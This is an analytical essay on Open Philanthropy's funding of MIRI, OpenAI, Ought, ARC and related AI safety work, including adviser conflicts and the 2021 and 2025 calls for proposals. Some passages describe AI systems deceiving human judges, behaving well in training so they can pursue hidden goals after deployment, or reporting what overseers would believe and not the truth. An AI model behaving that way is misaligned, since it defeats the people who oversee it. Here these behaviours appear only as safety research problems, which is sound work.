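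Because these grants overlapped, dividing each one by its length understates what MIRI received. MIRI (2019) counted $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, including $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. For 2019 it expected about $2.31 million, before the November addition. MIRI (2020) then combined the new grant with the second half of the original 2019 award and arrived at $4.38 million a year for two years. Counting money in the year Open Philanthropy paid it, and assuming that it paid the November addition straight away, gives these totals:

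| Year | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | One-year grant | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | First part of the 2017 grant | $1.25 million |
| 2018 | Second part, plus the retraining grant | $1.4 million |
| 2019 | Last part, half the original 2019 award and the addition | $2.85 million |
| 2020 and 2021 | Other half of the 2019 award, plus the 2020 grant | $4.38 million a year |

The total is about $14.8 million. MIRI may have spent some of the money later than the table implies, because it received the 2017 grant in three payments from 2017 to 2019 but had based its estimate on spending from 2018 to 2020.

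MIRI said that $4.38 million would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. In 2016 its budget was about $2 million, and Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of it. MIRI's budget had therefore grown to about 3.7 times its 2016 level, and Open Philanthropy's share of it to about 2.4 times. Open Philanthropy usually treated half of a budget as its limit, and did not explain in its account of the grant why it exceeded that.

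Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records $6,243,750 from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The remaining $1.46 million was to come from a new donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate. The partnership therefore did not add a separate judgement of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders covered Delo's part, so the size of the grant did not change.

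### Did MIRI pass the 2016 tests?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy set two conditions for renewing MIRI's grant. MIRI could meet the looser one with a stronger and clearer case for agent foundations, good results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. The stricter one required a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable.

The logical induction review arguably met the stricter condition, since Open Philanthropy said the review had strengthened the case that the research might be extremely valuable. But outsiders could not evaluate that case any more easily, because they could not read the review or learn who wrote it. Open Philanthropy did not cite results from MIRI's machine learning agenda as a reason for the 2017 increase, and the benefits it did cite were the ones it had already credited in 2016.

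Open Philanthropy published even less about the much larger increases that followed. In its accounts of both committee grants, it said that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the final figure. By its own account, the annual rate roughly tripled between 2018 and 2020 without a significant change in its view of the arguments. Its largest commitment to MIRI was well above the $1.5 million a year that it had rejected in 2016.

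This could still be consistent. If Open Philanthropy thought a small chance of great value justified funding about half of MIRI's budget, it would give more as MIRI grew, even without becoming more confident. The committee may also have had new evidence about MIRI that it kept private. But Open Philanthropy did not say it had applied the 2016 tests, and it does not appear to have published the more thorough reassessment it had expected to make around 2018.

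In its description of the committee, last updated in September 2019, Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not overseeing and vetting these grantees as much as it would like. It believed that individual donors sometimes took its investigations to be "deeper than is actually the case". This warning applies more to MIRI's later grants than to the 2016 one. A donor who knew about the 2016 review could easily have assumed that Open Philanthropy repeated it before each increase.

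Open Philanthropy was also trying to find out whether its past grants had worked. In his plans for 2019, Karnofsky made building a team that could assess the organisation's impact with some independence a major priority. A year later, Open Philanthropy had completed one major case study, for internal use. Karnofsky then wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it had put this work on hold because of staff changes and a greater focus on finding new causes.

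### Funding after 2020

Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its role to two teams, one working on building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks and the other on effective altruism in global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy appears to have announced no general grant to MIRI after the one in 2020, and it did not publicly explain why.

MIRI had less need for a grant by then. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023 after concluding that alignment research was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster. According to MIRI (2024), it had not needed to raise more money for some time because of its smaller research ambitions and the major support it received in 2020 and 2021. It still expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years.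 It did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also fund its new work.

A missing later grant could therefore mean that Open Philanthropy turned MIRI down, that MIRI did not ask, or that Open Philanthropy did not publicise the award. The last possibility became more likely after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, which features only selected grants on its website, according to a comment in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

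MIRI (2025) announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a $6 million target, and raised $3.4 million including matching funds. Soon afterwards it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, more than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for it. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) names Moskovitz as the donor and does not mention Coefficient Giving. By then, MIRI's main work was warning policymakers and the public about the race to build superintelligent AI.

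## Advisers whose own work Open Philanthropy funded

The four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 had their own research plans, and Open Philanthropy later funded some of that research. It recommended grants to OpenAI while Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked there, to Jacob Steinhardt's university laboratory, and to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory-focused nonprofit that Christiano founded.

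The public record covers advisers' advice to Open Philanthropy and its funding of their work fairly well, but it contains much less about how any one adviser influenced what MIRI received. The fact that Open Philanthropy funded an adviser's work does not show that their advice affected a rival's grant.

### *Concrete Problems* as a rival programme

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, while Open Philanthropy was still considering its first grant to MIRI. All four advisers were among the paper's six authors. According to MIRI (2016), the other two were John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. Amodei and Christopher Olah also worked at Google Brain, so four of the six were at labs that were building AI.

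The paper is about accidents that machine learning systems might cause, and its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover a mess so that its camera can't see it. It might need more human feedback than people have time to give. While learning, it might try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also learn habits in an office that are unsafe on a factory floor. For each problem, the paper suggests experiments that researchers could run on existing kinds of systems.

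MIRI wanted to prevent the same sort of disaster, but it began with how an ideal reasoner would work. The two programmes were compatible, and MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, partly overlapped with *Concrete Problems*. The programmes still competed for money and researchers. *Concrete Problems* is most useful if lessons from present methods carry over to much more capable systems, and agent foundations is most useful if they do not.

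Open Philanthropy also relied on its advisers' assumption when it compiled a list of example research topics. It had help from its technical advisers, whom it described as machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other AI researchers interested in alignment. To decide what mattered, Open Philanthropy supposed that developers would build powerful AI with the general methods most often used today, and asked how the results might fail to be aligned. That is a reasonable way to find useful problems, but it leaves out the case where advanced AI looks quite different, which is where Dewey thought MIRI's work was most likely to apply.

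The advisers' views also affected where Open Philanthropy thought safety researchers should work. In its account of the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy guessed that these researchers would do more good at institutions such as the top AI labs than at MIRI. It said this guess came mainly from its own and its advisers' intuition that safety research should be closely tied to cutting-edge AI development. Amodei and Olah worked at such labs, so they were not neutral on the question. Their employment does not show that their view was biased, though, because they may have taken those jobs because they already held it.

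### Which conflict the 2016 review guarded against

Open Philanthropy had steered the review away from older papers partly because Christiano might have worked on them. This stopped an adviser from reviewing his own work and reduced the risk that a friendly reviewer would help MIRI.

The opposite risk was that advisers would mark MIRI down because they preferred their own approach, and Open Philanthropy described no precaution against this. Only the advisers judged whether MIRI's agenda would reduce the risk from AI, and all of them had just put their names to an alternative.

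Open Philanthropy's questionnaire made the problem hard to avoid because it asked advisers whether they could think of other research directions, approaches or people better placed to overcome the obstacle that a paper addressed. One anonymous adviser listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt among the better approaches. If Christiano or Steinhardt wrote that review, he was recommending his own work, and if Amodei or Olah wrote it, he was recommending work by two of his co-authors.

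Neither would be improper, since the form invited such answers and researchers usually work on an approach because they think it is the best one. Anonymity presumably helped reviewers be frank, but without a reviewer's name, readers couldn't decide how much to discount the recommendation.

The advisers' opinions were also not fully independent of one another. One adviser had cited Christiano's view when reviewing the HOL paper. The same adviser wrote that anyone who found the case against MIRI open-and-shut had probably not engaged seriously with the argument for it. That is a sign of care, but agreement among four careful people is weaker evidence when they read and cite each other than when they reach the same view separately.

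### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, seven months after its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI over three years. At $10 million a year, this was 20 times the annual rate of MIRI's grant. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, founded in 2015, that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for high-quality basic research, for intensive analysis of future policy problems, and for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended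 on these benefits rather than on what the money would buy.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with an organisation outside academia and government that was explicitly working towards transformative AI, was advancing the field, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, relying largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, were by then OpenAI researchers. When they judged MIRI, Amodei was already at OpenAI, but Christiano was at Berkeley.

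Open Philanthropy did not say which advisers had recommended the two labs. Olah and Steinhardt, who had no job at OpenAI, could easily have recommended the same ones. OpenAI became one of the most important AI developers in the world, which supports the forecast about which labs would matter but does not show whether the partnership made anybody safer.

The forecast of when transformative AI would arrive also counted strongly for the OpenAI grant and strongly against the MIRI grant. Open Philanthropy thought that if it arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Its advisers had thought MIRI's work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI that soon. Someone who expected it to take 50 years could have agreed with the advisers on everything else and still wanted to divide the money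 quite differently.

Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for the size of the grant. It found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would prepare it for more possible futures than supporting any one line of research. OpenAI also had other large sources of money, so $10 million a year would not make it too dependent on one funder. That was less true of Open Philanthropy's other grantees in the field.

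### Who examined it, and who lived with whom

Open Philanthropy did not name the investigator for the OpenAI grant, although it had named Beckstead as the main investigator for the MIRI grant. It described visiting OpenAI's office, talking with OpenAI's leaders, and discussing the grant with its own technical advisers and with other organisations, including AI labs and groups focused on safety. It did not mention commissioning an outside review.

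Part of the difference is that Open Philanthropy was not paying OpenAI for a research agenda, so it had no set of papers to send to professors. But an informed sceptic could have tested some of the claims in the case for the grant, such as that a board seat would give Open Philanthropy real influence and that OpenAI's leaders closely shared its values. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis, at its launch, on distributing AI broadly, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement. It wrote that communicating its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult", so readers could not test that part.

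Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Tuna approved Open Philanthropy's grants, and Karnofsky would take the board seat.

Disclosing these relationships lets readers discount the judgement, but it does not change how anyone reached it. Open Philanthropy did not describe any step it took because of them, such as asking Karnofsky to leave the decision to someone else, though it may have taken precautions over OpenAI without publishing them. With MIRI, it had at least adjusted the selection of papers. Open Philanthropy later changed its policy on disclosing relationships publicly, so the lack of a disclosure for a later grant does not mean there was nothing to disclose.

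Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, to ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. These tests concern an organisation's conduct and set no standard for research, so the grant is poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy considered good theory. It is good evidence of how much Open Philanthropy relied on its advisers for decisions far outside reviewing papers.

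### The complaint and Steinhardt's reply

Wei Dai noticed that all four advisers on the MIRI review leaned towards machine learning, and compared that grant with OpenAI's in the discussion below *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. For the OpenAI grant, Dai saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had consulted advisers as likely to be critical, such as HRAD researchers, and two of its advisers were OpenAI employees. Dai thought this did not look very good as an effort to avoid blind spots and bias.

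Steinhardt replied for himself, not Open Philanthropy. He was fairly critical of deep learning, OpenAI's approach, but still thought the OpenAI grant was a pretty good idea. He could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning over time. Steinhardt agreed that the public account of the grant reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy and that people were right to ask for better, but he was not sure that adding HRAD researchers as advisers was the right solution. He said Open Philanthropy regularly consulted MIRI's staff, though he did not know whether it had consulted them about OpenAI.

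His point about Christiano is a fair defence of the MIRI review. A reviewer who had tried an approach and then left it could be expected to understand it, and Christiano was more hopeful about MIRI than the other three. But his point does not answer the complaint that nobody with a reason to be critical had examined the OpenAI grant. Christiano worked at OpenAI, so he could not be that reviewer.

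Dai answered that the Agent Foundations Forum, a website where researchers discussed this kind of theory, would have been a good place to look for people who knew MIRI's work. Dai named eight, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski, Vadim Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Three of the eight had joined MIRI, but only after its grant.

Some of these people would have been awkward reviewers of MIRI. Kosoy wrote *Optimal Predictors*, one of the drafts that Open Philanthropy sent out, Demski co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*, and Benson-Tilsen co-wrote *Logical Induction*. The field was so small that people who understood the work well had often helped to produce it. Open Philanthropy could still have asked one of the others, such as Armstrong, for a view on MIRI's relevance. These ties did not matter for the OpenAI grant, because someone who had written about logical uncertainty could have criticised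 a plan to support a deep learning laboratory with no greater conflict of interest than Amodei and Christiano had on the other side.

Open Philanthropy had spoken to safety-focused organisations, possibly including MIRI, before making the grant, so the exchange did not establish that it had failed to hear criticism. Dai's complaint is stronger as a point about what Open Philanthropy published. It published nine reviews of three MIRI papers, most sceptical or mixed and one clearly favourable, but no comparable assessment of OpenAI.

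### Ought and trust in Christiano's judgement

The clearest case of one adviser's opinion supporting a grant is Open Philanthropy's May 2018 recommendation of $525,000 for Ought, a new nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher. Dewey investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives four reasons for it, one of which is that Christiano was excited by Ought's plan and work, and "we trust his judgement".

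Ought planned to study deliberation and amplification, the part of Christiano's approach that divides a hard question into small ones. To judge whether a 200-page contract is fair, for example, one person might check a single clause, another might compare two that could conflict, and a third might combine their answers. If enough people or AI systems could do demanding work this way, and people could trust each small step, people might be able to trust the final answer.

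Open Philanthropy cited an essay by Christiano to explain why this research was relevant to alignment. Christiano was the source of the theory and a reference for the people testing it, and he also gave Ought a grant from his own money. The grant is some evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his opinion of a project built on his ideas any more independent.

Dewey also planned to check on Ought once a year with another technical adviser. He expected to lean strongly towards renewing or increasing support for Ought if its research progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its advisers. Other measures of success mattered less. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic publications and would treat any as a bonus.

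Dewey investigated a second grant, of $1 million over two years, in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a third, of $1,593,333, in January 2020, and names the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator instead of Dewey. The three grants total about $3.1 million. Only the first has a public statement that relies on Christiano by name, so his influence on the other two is an inference.

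Christiano's approval helped Ought get funding from Open Philanthropy, though the money did not go to him. His approval may not have been enough on its own, because Dewey also liked Stuhlmüller's flexibility, Ought's link with a Stanford professor and the prototypes it had already built.

### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), received its first recorded grant from Open Philanthropy, for $265,000, in March 2022. It received a second that November, for $1.25 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants database listed only these two grants to ARC.

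Open Philanthropy explained both grants briefly. For the smaller one, it wrote that ARC worked on alignment strategies that industry could adopt today and that could scale to future machine learning systems. It described the larger one in almost the same terms. Open Philanthropy appears not to have published a review of ARC's research or named an investigator for either grant. Both grants came after the committee had closed, so a program officer or a team presumably handled them. It is unclear whether Christiano was still advising Open Philanthropy by then, or whether any of the other 2016 advisers gave an opinion.

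Someone may have looked closely at ARC's programme even though the description is short. Without a published review, readers can't tell how the programme would have done on the tests that the advisers applied in 2016.

ARC's first major problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose a system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the footage will look normal, but the system may have worked out that the diamond is gone. Its developers want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully. They can reward correct answers only in cases they can check, and in those cases a system that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports whatever a human viewer would believe. Training may therefore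 produce either one. ARC worked on this by proposing a training method, looking for a conceivable situation in which it would fail, and trying again.

Its later work on heuristic arguments is more mathematical. It concerns how to estimate a quantity that nobody can prove or calculate exactly. One starts by assuming that things are unrelated, then corrects the estimate whenever someone points out a connection. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6. If the two properties were unrelated, 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of numbers would have both. But every number with either property is even. Half of all numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so the corrected estimate is

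1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12,

which is exactly right. ARC hoped to explain the behaviour of neural networks with arguments of this kind. If the usual explanation for a reassuring camera image is that the diamond is in its place, a method that noticed an image with a different explanation could raise an alarm.

The advisers would probably have found this programme more relevant than MIRI's papers, because it is about trained networks, the kind of system they expected, and the obstacle is easy to connect with a disaster. The adviser who found nothing about safety in *Inductive Coherence* could hardly have said the same about the vault. ARC also wanted methods that would not need much more computing power than training the system in the first place, which answers the complaint about unlimited computing power, at least as an aim.

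ARC's work might have done no better on progress. ARC had stated the vault problem clearly but had not solved it, so an outside reviewer could not have estimated how long a graduate student would need to reproduce the solution. For heuristic arguments, ARC listed properties that a good estimation method should have, but it had no general method with those properties. Reviewers had asked why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and they could have asked the same about ARC's. Both groups also wanted sensible numbers for unproved mathematical claims, and the main difference was that ARC aimed to apply them to real networks.

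Choosing a reviewer would also have been difficult, because the adviser who had thought about these questions longest was now the applicant. Open Philanthropy had faced a similar difficulty with MIRI and responded by organising an elaborate review.

The amounts do not suggest that Open Philanthropy was especially generous to ARC. ARC's larger grant was worth $625,000 a year, about a seventh of what MIRI received annually in 2020 and 2021, though ARC may have been smaller or asked for less. Both of ARC's grants were for general support, so some of the money may have paid for its separate team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, which later became the organisation METR, rather than for theory.

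### Grants connected with Steinhardt and Olah

Steinhardt became a professor at UC Berkeley after the MIRI review. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for research he would direct, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Dewey was again the investigator. The money would let Steinhardt fund students working on machine learning topics such as robustness (how reliably a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions) and value learning (how a system could learn what people want). Robustness to new conditions is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*.

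Open Philanthropy separately recommended $100,000 for the laboratory's operations. Later, in May 2025, it recommended another $2,587,634 over three years for computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. These three grants total about $3.8 million. Little of this was for theoretical proposals of the kind that MIRI submitted, since a laboratory that needs that much computing power is mostly running experiments.

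Steinhardt was probably an adviser and a grantee at the same time. The Hertz Foundation's undated profile *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* describes him as both an assistant professor at Berkeley and a technical adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project. Nothing published suggests that he took part in decisions about his own grants.

The only grant publicly connected with Olah appears to be $25,000 in March 2017 for the Distill Prize, which rewarded clear explanations of machine learning. Olah was another of the prize's donors, along with Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean and DeepMind, so the grant is no evidence that Open Philanthropy funded his work. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support* includes an estimate of a 60% chance that the prize would have gone ahead equally well without the grant. Open Philanthropy hoped the prize would encourage people to understand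 fully how machine learning systems work, which was also the aim of Olah's research.

### Whether the advice cost MIRI money

The table lists what is on record for each of the four advisers. The last column includes only effects that can be traced to one person.

| Adviser | Role in the 2016 review | Connected funding | Traceable effect on MIRI's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Reviewed MIRI's papers | $30 million to OpenAI, his employer | None |
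| Christiano | Reviewed papers and logical induction | The same OpenAI grant, and $1.5 million to ARC | His optimism helped MIRI in 2016 |
| Steinhardt | Reviewed MIRI's papers | About $3.8 million for his laboratory | None |
| Olah | Reviewed MIRI's papers | None for his own research | None |

As a group, the advisers almost certainly affected MIRI's first grant, since Open Philanthropy rejected $1.5 million a year mainly because of doubts the advisers shared. Those doubts cost MIRI at most $1 million in the first year, the difference between $1.5 million and the $500,000 it received. The figure may be lower, because Dewey had studied the agenda himself without being persuaded, and he and his colleagues might have settled on a similar grant without the advisers.

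Advisers also helped MIRI by generally agreeing in 2016 that it deserved some support for having drawn attention to the alignment problem early. When Open Philanthropy more than doubled MIRI's annual funding in 2017, it relied partly on a favourable review from someone whom at least one close adviser had rated as outstanding.

Simple self-interest is a weak explanation for the advisers' doubts, because every grant in the table came after the MIRI review, ARC's by more than five years. The advisers could have guessed that they might get funding, since Open Philanthropy had already said it wanted to fund work related to *Concrete Problems*. But they had chosen that kind of research before Open Philanthropy offered to pay for any of it.

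A more likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy both consulted and funded these researchers because it trusted their judgement about AI. Disclosing friendships or asking people to withdraw from decisions would do little about the errors this can cause. If the four were wrong to think that lessons from present methods would apply to far more capable systems, they were wrong about both MIRI's research and their own. A fifth adviser who agreed with them would not have noticed the mistake, so Open Philanthropy would have needed one who expected their approach to fail.

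## Staff turnover after 2019 and the calls for proposals of 2021 and 2025

Advisers could affect a grant only through the staff who asked for their opinions, and nearly all of those staff left between 2021 and 2023. In the same period, Open Philanthropy began to publish calls for proposals in alignment research, which described in advance the kind of work it wanted. Only Dewey's 2017 essay gives fuller public evidence of what it expected from theory.

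### Who judged the grants

Dewey ran the technical AI safety programme in its first years, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021 both reported to Nick Beckstead, who had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI, and Asya Bergal worked with them half-time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other roles in 2021.

For roughly the next year, nobody was in charge of the whole programme. Karnofsky handled the larger grants, including those to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, while Bergal handled the smaller ones. ARC received its first grant during this period, in March 2022, so one of them probably handled it. Karnofsky then gave up grantmaking to work on AI risk directly, and Bergal moved full time to the team that recruits and trains people for the field.

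Ajeya Cotra, who had written a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, began making grants in late 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable fund collapsed that November, and Cotra was soon working full time on emergency grants to people who had relied on the fund's money. She could not run a more normal programme until about the end of January 2023.

Cotra led the programme in 2024 and contributed to the strategy for AI grants in 2025, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, her profile at METR, where she now works. Her successor, Peter Favaloro, is an economist by training. According to Coefficient Giving's *Peter Favaloro*, he is the program director who leads technical AI safety grantmaking, and he previously oversaw research on how to divide money between catastrophic risks.

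| Period | Main judges of technical grants | Newest public guide to what they wanted from theory |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2019 | Dewey | The 2016 MIRI review, then Dewey's 2017 essay |
| About 2019 to 2021 | Dewey and Olsson, later under Beckstead, with Bergal half-time | Dewey's essay, then the 2021 call |
| Late 2021 to late 2022 | Karnofsky and Bergal | The 2021 call |
| Late 2022 to 2024 | Cotra, joined by Max Nadeau in October 2023 | The 2021 call, by then closed |
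| 2025 onwards | Favaloro, Nadeau and Jake Mendel, with new colleagues from 2026 | The 2025 call |

These people did not decide every grant for theory, since the voting committee set MIRI's from 2019 until it closed.

Open Philanthropy first gave Dewey a grant in May 2021, which suggests that he had left the organization before the call for proposals took shape that summer. It recommended another $175,000 in 2022 for a website explaining the risk from AI and for proposals for safety experiments, according to its *Daniel Dewey AI alignment projects 2022* (2022). Neither project continued his assessment of theoretical agendas.

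### The 2021 call

Beckstead started the 2021 call and wrote its main text with Bergal. They put a draft online in August and asked alignment researchers for comments, although Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions. Beckstead and Bergal published the final version in October, with a deadline of 10 January 2022. By then Beckstead had left, and Bergal handled the applications.

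The call had a main text and four research directions, each with its own document. Bergal, who posted them as abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, credited these authors:

| Part | Authors credited |
|---|---|
| Main text | Bergal and Beckstead |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Bergal, Beckstead and Jacob Steinhardt |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | Bergal, Beckstead and Ajeya Cotra |
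| Interpretability | Bergal and Beckstead |
| Truthful and honest AI | Bergal, Beckstead and Owain Evans |

Bergal and Beckstead are named on every part, so any third person named was presumably the main writer. Steinhardt was one of the 2016 advisers, and by 2021 Open Philanthropy was funding his Berkeley laboratory, so a researcher it funded helped define one of the four kinds of work that other researchers could propose. Neither Steinhardt nor Evans was on Open Philanthropy's staff, but Cotra was. Christopher Olah, another of the 2016 advisers, was a leading researcher on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He is a likely author of the part on interpretability, but its byline does not include him.

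Beckstead and Bergal restricted the call to projects that worked with deep learning systems. They considered only futures in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks, and in which developers might train it with rewards based on human judgement. They listed four ways in which such training could fail:

- People cannot give good feedback, because the work is too complex to check. An AI system might design a national power grid that no engineer has time to verify.
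- The system has learned the wrong goal and knows enough about its human judges to make a bad design look good.
- It behaves well throughout training, but in a new situation it pursues an unintended goal just as skilfully.
- It behaves well in training because it has an unintended goal and would have a better chance of achieving it once people start using it.

Each applicant had to write two to five pages describing the project's steps, the outcome they hoped for, and how that outcome would help with one of these failures or otherwise make AI systems less likely to take power from people. Beckstead and Bergal wanted most of the space to go to the first two points, but said they would examine the third critically. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked its advisers to work out whether a paper would reduce AI risk. Now the applicants had to make that case themselves, using an account of the risk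 written by Beckstead and Bergal. The two warned that their account might not represent Open Philanthropy's views as a whole.

### What the restriction meant for pure theory

A reader of the draft asked whether there would be another call for safety research that applied equally well to systems not based on deep learning. Open Philanthropy answered that this call was an experiment and it did not know whether it would issue more. It was happy to fund proposals that applied to both kinds of system if they fitted the directions it had listed, but it would judge them by how well they dealt with the problems of deep learning.

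Suppose a mathematician had found a faster way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements. The result would hold for any reasoner, including a neural network, so its generality would not have disqualified it. But the mathematician would have had to place it under one of the four directions and show how it would help, say, a person judging that power grid. Without this connection, the proposal would have failed even if the proof was correct and original.

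This rule set the scope of the call and was not a verdict on other theory. In a footnote to the draft *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Beckstead and Bergal (2021) acknowledged that approaches that did not rely on human feedback might work, and said only that the call was about something else. The call also allowed conceptual work. Under truthful and honest AI, applicants could propose definitions and concepts useful to machine learning research. One example might be a precise account of what it means for a neural network to believe something, since the call defined an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs.

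The draft application form also gave applicants the option of naming people who could vouch for their ability to carry out the project, and said that references from people who had done alignment research were especially valuable. Someone already known in that small field would have found such references easier to get than a logician or philosopher outside it.

### How the 2021 proposals did

Beckstead and Bergal planned to assess proposals in two stages. Applicants would hear by late February 2022 whether they had passed the first, might then have to answer questions or attend an interview, and would get a final answer by late March. The call did not specify who would read the proposals or whether outside experts would review them. Applicants could normally ask for up to $1 million over two years, up from $750,000 in the draft. Grantees had to submit a three-page report every six months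 and could not renew their grants.

The first list of awards, in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), totals $14,459,002 and names 24 recipients, 19 of them at universities or similar institutes. If the list was complete, the average grant was about $600,000. Seven recipients worked on human feedback, seven on truthful AI, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks. The remaining two, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and James Payor, are listed separately. A later Good Ventures page of the same name (2022) lists a total of $16,604,737 and adds recipients such as Surya Ganguli of Stanford.

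Neither Steinhardt nor Evans is on the first list, so there is no sign that either won money under criteria he had helped to write. MIRI and ARC are not on it either, but nothing indicates that they applied. Open Philanthropy did not describe the individual projects. Some may have contained a good deal of theory, although all had to involve deep learning in some way.

### The search for a theory specialist

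By autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy had split its AI work between a governance team and a technical team, both short of staff. Cotra estimated that the technical team had recommended about $25 million in grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. This was considerably more than in each of the previous several years, although fewer people were doing the work. She thought the amount could easily double with more staff, and told potential recruits that they would be building a new version of the programme from the ground up.

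During the same hiring round, Cotra added a position for a specialist in one part of the field, and gave interpretability and alignment theory as examples. This shows that she thought a grantmaker might need expertise in theory that a generalist might not have, though it did not commit Open Philanthropy to hiring a theorist.

Open Philanthropy appears never to have announced that it had filled such a post with a specialist in theory. Its next known technical hire was Jake Mendel. According to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*, he joined in November 2024 with a master's degree in mathematics, after working as a research scientist at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. He could probably follow a proof, but judging a theoretical agenda also requires a view on which problems matter. A few months after he arrived, Open Philanthropy said that it might lack the expertise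 to judge some kinds of theoretical agenda.

### The 2025 call

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It marked eight of its 21 research areas as favourites, warned that it would set a high bar in three others, and left the remaining ten unmarked.

Open Philanthropy published the call under its own name. Nadeau, Mendel and Favaloro are the most likely authors, because the first two were the team's technical grantmakers at the time and Favaloro was already leading the programme or about to. Open Philanthropy did not name the technical advisers it consulted about the list, so it is unclear whether any of the four from 2016 took part or whether the advisers included existing grantees.

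Open Philanthropy gave the detailed criteria for each area in a separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025). Four of the areas were wholly or partly theoretical:

| Area | Marking | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal activity | Favourite | Preferably, cases where plain sampling can check the estimate |
| Inductive biases of training | None | Realistic assumptions, and claims that hold for real networks |
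| Conceptual clarity about AI risk, including the nature of agency | High bar | Deep knowledge of earlier work, and a record of clear writing or philosophical progress |
| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | High bar | A record in a field with little feedback, and a strong case that the problem is solvable |

### Theory that someone can check

The favourite among these areas starts from the difficulty of finding rare failures by testing. Suppose a widely used model does something disastrous once in every 100 million runs. A developer who tests it on a million inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem, but if the model runs a billion times a day, the problem would occur about ten times a day.

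Open Philanthropy wanted ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event to happen. In importance sampling, researchers test the model mostly on inputs that are likely to produce the bad output, then correct for having chosen them so often. This method fails if nobody can find such inputs. Open Philanthropy was more interested in activation extrapolation, in which researchers record a network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, describe the pattern mathematically, and calculate how often the activity would be extreme enough to produce the bad output.

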